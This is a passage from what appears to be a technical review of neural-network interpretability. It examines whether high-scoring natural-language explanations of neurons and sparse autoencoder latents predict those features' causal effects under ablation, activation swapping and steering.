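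The ablation scoring that Bills and colleagues considered ideal replaces a neuron's real activations with the scorer's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes. A wrong prediction lowers the score more where the model relies more on the neuron. If later layers ignored the "stop" neuron when the text mentioned bus stops, wrongly predicting that it was active there would not lower the score.

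But ablation scoring doesn't test whether an explanation describes the neuron's effect. If "active on periods" perfectly predicted the neuron's activations, substituting those predictions would leave the output unchanged, so the explanation would get a perfect score whether the neuron signals a capital letter or counts sentences. The finding that simulation was a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring therefore doesn't show that simulation scores predict what a neuron does.

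### Why a prediction might fail

Suppose the explanation "bank loans" has a high score, but steering doesn't make the model write about loans. This could happen for at least four reasons, and ruling out each one would require different evidence.

| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The explanation is wrong about when the feature is active | It also holds on new texts, including hard negatives |
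| The explanation is right about that, but the feature has some other effect | No other description fits the effect better |
| The effect depends on many features together | Changing the whole group works no better than changing one |
| The intervention was unsuitable, for example too weak | The same intervention works on features with known effects |

The score is meant to measure how well the explanation predicts activations, so by that standard only a wrong explanation would count against it.

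### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is". A model that can do this task answers 2024 when Y is 2023, and 2001 when Y is 2000. If a neuron represents the year, then copying its activation from the 2000 prompt into a run on the 2023 prompt should change the answer to 2001. In simplified notation, the requirement is

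$$M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)=M(s)$$

Here $b$ is the prompt the model is reading, $s$ is the prompt that supplies the activation, and $M$ is the model's answer. The left side is the answer to $b$ when neuron $a$ is set to its activation on $s$. The equation should hold for every pair of prompts. Huang and colleagues require a task that the model solves perfectly, so that the model's mistakes on the task can't be the reason the equation fails.

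Their experiments covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for about 80,000 of the explanations. In one number task, the model had to convert units, as in "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (3.2". In other tasks, it had to change a verb's tense or name a country's capital. For each task, they copied the activations of groups of neurons, ranging from 1% of a layer to the whole layer. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so the smallest group had 64 neurons.

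They chose these groups in three ways. The first ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept. The second ranked them by token-activation correlation, which favours neurons that are active on the concept's tokens and inactive on the other tokens in the test prompts. The third picked neurons at random.

On most tasks, intervening on neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as intervening on random neurons. The exception was numbers, where choosing neurons by explanation worked better than chance but far worse than choosing them by token-activation correlation. In the first layer, intervening on the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations produced 80% of the effect of intervening on the whole layer.

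Token-activation correlation, a purely lexical measure that uses only which tokens activate a neuron, predicted causal effects better than GPT-4's explanations did. A neuron can therefore respond to particular words and also have a causal role. For example, a neuron that only detects numbers may be necessary for the model to convert miles to kilometres.

The comparison favours the lexical measure, though, because Huang and colleagues calculated the correlations on the test prompts themselves, while the explanations came from other text. Copying an activation changes nothing if the neuron has the same activation on both prompts, so a neuron that is inactive throughout the test can't have any effect. The lexical ranking automatically avoids such neurons, but the ranking by explanation could include a neuron labelled "years, mostly from the 1980s" that is inactive on every prompt about miles.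 Calculating the correlations on separate prompts would show how much of the lexical measure's advantage remains.

Copying the whole first layer changed the answers, so the intervention worked there. In middle and later layers, Huang and colleagues found effects only when they changed several neighbouring layers together, so a failure in one of those layers is harder to interpret.

Changing a single neuron wasn't enough in any task tested, which suggests that the effects are spread over many neurons. But that doesn't explain why a group of neurons chosen by explanation did worse than an equally large group chosen by tokens.

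Many of the explanations were probably wrong or too vague, even about what activates the neurons. If neurons labelled "numbers" had reliably responded to numbers, the ranking by explanation should have picked many of the same neurons as the ranking by tokens. This fits the average precision of 0.64 that Huang and colleagues found for even the highest-scoring explanations. They also point out that "numerical values" could describe both a neuron that detects a number and one that compares two numbers.

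### Explanations of a feature's effects

Paulo and colleagues suspected that some features get low scores because their effects are easier to describe than the texts that activate them. They call these output features. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words connected with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its ordinary explanation had a detection score of 0.6.

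For such features, they wrote new explanations based on the effects. They took 40 passages that activated a latent and cut each one off at the first active token. The explainer saw ten of them, with the tokens whose probabilities rose most when the latent's activation increased. On the other 30, the model wrote up to eight more tokens with the extra activation and eight without it. The intervention score measures how much the altered text raises the probability that a scorer gives to the explanation:

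$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(e\mid \text{steered text})-\log p(e\mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

If the scorer gave the explanation $e$ a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 4% after steered text, the difference in log probability would be $\ln 4\approx 1.39$.

A strong enough intervention can make nearly any feature look easy to explain, because the model just repeats a word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of the intervention on each latent so that they all changed the next-token probabilities by roughly the same amount, measured by KL divergence. With effects matched this way, latents from the trained SAE scored differently from those of a random SAE, and their explanations did better than shuffled ones, so the test can detect real effects.

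In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, but Paulo and colleagues used a different explanation for each score. Fuzzing tested an explanation based on what activates the latent, and intervention scoring tested one based on the latent's effects. The correlation suggests that latents with one kind of simple description are slightly less likely to have the other. Arad and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations based on activations are negatively related to causal role, but it can't show whether a high fuzzing score makes an explanation better or worse at predicting effects. It therefore can't help decide among the reasons for a failed prediction.

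Intervention scoring can also reward lexical matching, just as detection scoring can. If a latent makes the model write "reputation" several times, a scorer can recognise the explanation "reputation" from that word alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested ordinary explanations on steered text and compared them with two other kinds, which an explainer writes from lists of tokens. The first list contains the tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses, found by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix. The second contains the tokens whose scores change most when the feature's activation is raised on 32 random prompts. Neither kind requires a search for passages that activate the feature.

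Each explanation was tested in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The explanation passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge read the explanation and three sets of texts, one produced by steering with the feature and two by steering with randomly chosen features. The judge had to pick the set that fitted the explanation, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

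Explanations based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those based on output tokens usually did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources did best overall, and for Gemma 2 2B it improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

The research organisation Transluce had already selected one group of the ordinary explanations by score. It had generated several explanations per neuron for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one with the highest simulation score. These explanations did best of all on the input test, but they did worse on the output test than the explanations based on output tokens. Choosing by simulation score therefore improved the description of what activates a neuron without closing the gap in describing its effects.

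All the explanations were tested on the same steered texts, and the better results of some show that many of the texts did contain a recognisable effect. An unsuitable intervention therefore can't account for the gap between methods. Where the ordinary explanation missed a recognisable effect, it either was wrong about what activates the feature or described only what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' averages don't separate these two failures, but researchers could do so by counting the explanations that passed the input test and failed the output test.

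The output test was also noisy. The judge's accuracy reached about 66% for latents trained on the residual stream, the running total that layers add to, but only 45% to 50% for those trained on the output of a single layer's neurons. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them for about half of the residual-stream latents and about a fifth to a quarter of the others.

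Random features make easy alternatives, just as random passages make easy comparison texts. If steering produces text about loans and the alternatives are about birds and computer code, the judge can pick the right set whether the explanation is "the word bank", "money and finance" or "a bank refuses someone a loan". Finding the most accurate explanation would require alternatives steered with similar features.

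Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 latents, considering only explanations that passed both tests.

| Relation between the explanations | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| The output explanation is a broader version of the other | 23% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

So in nearly two thirds of the cases, what activated the latent indicated fairly well what it promoted. The sample probably overstates the usual agreement, because it excluded explanations that failed either test.

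Another experiment shows a more direct link between the words a latent promotes and the words that activate it. Some latents are "dead", meaning they were never active in the text researchers searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output tokens of 1,850 dead latents to build prompts that might activate them. They succeeded with 62% of the latents from the residual stream and 9% of the others. For 73% of the latents they activated, a prompt with only a start-of-text marker and one of the tokens was enough. With 1,600 prompts per latent, some successes could be accidental, but many latents seem to respond to the same words they promote or suppress.

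### Four measures of the same explanation

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, scored explanations on four measures, three of them about activations and one about effects:

- Clarity is high if texts written from the explanation activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- Responsiveness is high if natural texts that contain the concept activate the feature more strongly than texts that don't.
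- Purity is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on texts that contain the concept.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

For faithfulness, the model continues random texts with the feature at several settings, and a judge decides which continuations contain the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that contain it when the feature is at zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, the score is

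$$\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

An increase from 2% to 19% would give a score of 0.17, which was the average for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. The average for neurons in the same layer was close to zero.

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The neurons' explanations did reasonably well on the measures of activation, so wrong explanations can't be the main reason for the neurons' faithfulness of 0.01. The intervention may have been too weak. For neurons, Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's existing activation on a random text, which has little effect if that activation is near zero. For latents, they scaled the highest activation found anywhere in the data. The difference in faithfulness between neurons (0.01) and latents (0.17) could therefore come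 from the strength of the intervention. The neurons' effects may also depend on groups of neurons.

When Puri and colleagues gave the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and responsiveness from 0.76 to 0.81, but faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Because the latents and interventions stayed the same, this is some of the most direct evidence that explanations can get better at predicting activations without getting better at predicting the effects of interventions.

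They also compared several sources of explanations, including one based on TF-IDF, a formula that picks out the characteristic words of a set of texts.

| Source of the explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues' explainer | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Characteristic words (TF-IDF) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
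| Tokens the latent promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Characteristic words predicted the effects of steering no worse than explanations written by language models did. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, too, a lexical method did at least as well as a more sophisticated one on a causal test. The faithfulness score for Puri and colleagues' own explanations was 0.17 in one comparison and 0.21 in another, so small differences in faithfulness mean little.

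The explanations based on promoted tokens reached 0.29, so some steered texts had a recognisable effect that the other explanations didn't describe. But 0.29 is still low, and much of the remaining failure could come from latents with weak or diffuse effects, or from unsuitable settings. Faithfulness also doesn't capture features that suppress a concept, and the judge didn't check whether the steered text was still coherent.

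Simulation scores did not predict the other measures well. Puri and colleagues selected the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose explanations had simulation scores in the top 10%. Clarity and responsiveness for these neurons were only marginally better than average, and purity was worse.

### Choosing features for steering

Arad and colleagues found that steering works better with features that have high output scores, meaning that they strongly promote their own list of 20 tokens. They steered two sizes of Gemma 2 with randomly chosen features and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each text. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random, rather than by score, brought no significant improvement.

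This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same tokens. Arad and colleagues therefore also used AxBench, a public set of steering tests. Its judge rates from 0 to 2 whether the text contains a described concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

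| Steering method, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues' replication | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering improved the score two- to threefold over AxBench's original results. Over their own replication, the improvement was a factor of about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering still helped when the steering method was the same, so the method can't be the only reason for the original failures.

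They also found that latents with high input scores, which respond most strongly to the tokens in their own list, were relatively poor for steering. Naming a word should usually explain such latents well, so they may well get high explanation scores. But Arad and colleagues didn't score any explanations, so their experiment can't show whether high-scoring ones are worse guides to steering or whether wrong explanations caused any of the failures.

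Arad and colleagues' result need not conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that responses to particular tokens predicted causal effects, because the two experiments test different effects. Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons pass on information about a word the model has just read, whereas Arad and colleagues tested whether a latent makes the model write certain words. The latent that detects "primary" could do well on Huang and colleagues' test, because later layers seem to use it to predict "school", but it rarely makes the model write "primary".

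Activation statistics that do better than explanations may still not find the best features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the common practice of choosing the features whose activations are most closely related to a behaviour was not the most effective. Other features with directions similar to that of a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour tended to steer comparably well. If an SAE has split a concept between several features, an accurate explanation of one of them might describe only part of what produces the behaviour.

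*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares whole SAEs rather than single features. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's version of detection, and steering with AxBench's ratings. They then calculated Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of SAEs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

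The correlation ($\tau$) between SAEs' interpretability scores and their steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a $\tau$ of 0.54 when about 50 latents were active per token. It was slightly negative with about 520 or 820 active latents, but there were only 15 SAEs at each level, so this could be due to chance.

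Choosing latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by about 53% on average over choosing by output score. The researchers report that the link between interpretability and steering then disappeared. But according to the paper's outline of its method, that analysis compares interpretability with how much each SAE gained from the selection. If every SAE had gained the same amount, interpretability would have no correlation with the gain, even though the more interpretable SAEs would still be better for steering.

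Because the study compares averages, it can't show whether the latents with the best explanations also steered well. A weak link between averages is compatible with a strong link within each SAE or with no link. The study therefore doesn't rule out any of the four reasons for a failed prediction.

### When the ablation ranking is misleading

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan ranked SAE latents by how much the model's predictions got worse when they set each latent to zero. They then compared detection scores for the 100 latents with the largest effects with those for 100 random ones. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, alternated between writing the explanations and testing them.

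The first pair of columns gives the AUROC with Qwen explaining and Mistral scoring, and the second pair reverses the roles.

| SAE | Most damaging (Qwen explains) | Random (Qwen explains) | Most damaging (Mistral explains) | Random (Mistral explains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.714 |
| GPT-2, corrected | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.831 | 0.783 |
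| Llama 3.1 8B, corrected | 0.742 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.772 |

When Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral judged them, explanations of the latents that seemed to matter most in the ordinary GPT-2 SAE were no better than guessing. When the two models swapped roles, the gap for the same latents shrank from 0.28 to 0.05. Much of the gap must therefore have come from Qwen's explanations or Mistral's judgements, but the swap doesn't show which because it changed both roles at once.

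The ranking was also misleading. In the middle layer of GPT-2, 97% of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, because a few activations are extremely large at certain tokens. The ordinary SAE rebuilds this direction by adding up many latents that each point only partly along it, and their components in other directions cancel out.

Suppose the SAE has to produce a value of 10 along the main direction. Two latents could each contribute 5, with sideways parts of 11.5 and −11.5 that cancel. Setting one latent to zero leaves only 5 along the main direction and a sideways error of 11.5, which can badly disrupt later layers. That damage would make the latent look important even if it represented nothing in particular.

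Delisle and Tan found good evidence for this account. In four models, removing only the sideways part of the most damaging latents did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing those latents completely. The latents also varied from one training run to another. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most damaging had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start.

The ranking also depended on the type of ablation. When Delisle and Tan replaced each GPT-2 latent's nonzero activations with other nonzero values from its range, 83% of the 50 most damaging latents recurred in another run. Antverg and Belinkov's results for BERT similarly depended on how they changed the neurons.

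To correct the problem, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the data before training a new SAE, then added it back to the reconstruction. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the most damaging GPT-2 latents now had an average AUROC of 0.727. These latents come from a different SAE, so the increase doesn't mean that explanations of the original ones improved. It does show that the original gap was not a general property of the features GPT-2 relies on.

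Llama 3.1 8B also has a dominant direction, but it appears mostly at the first token of a text, and the latents that rebuild it make up less of the damage ranking. In its ordinary SAE, there was no gap between the scores of the most damaging latents and those of random ones. After the correction, the most damaging latents scored lower than random ones. Across all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested, the most damaging latents in the corrected SAEs scored about 0.04 lower than random ones on average with Qwen explaining, and 0.02 lower with Mistral explaining. The features that matter most may be slightly harder to explain, but the original GPT-2 result greatly exaggerates the difference.

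In a further experiment, Delisle and Tan kept the original SAEs but excluded from the ranking the latents that rebuild the dominant direction. They chose five of the 50 most damaging latents and copied their activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, to make the model switch between "is" and "are". An edit succeeded only if the model also kept its original choice when they copied activations from a sentence in which a noun other than the subject had changed.

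| Model | Success with the original ranking | Success with the corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% |

Gemma 2 2B, whose original ranking didn't have the problem, stayed at 64% to 65%. In the three affected models, the latents that did the most damage when removed were useless for this edit, but others in the same SAE could sometimes control the verb. A low explanation score for a latent whose removal does a lot of damage is therefore weak evidence that explanations miss what matters in a model, unless another intervention confirms that the latent has a specific effect.
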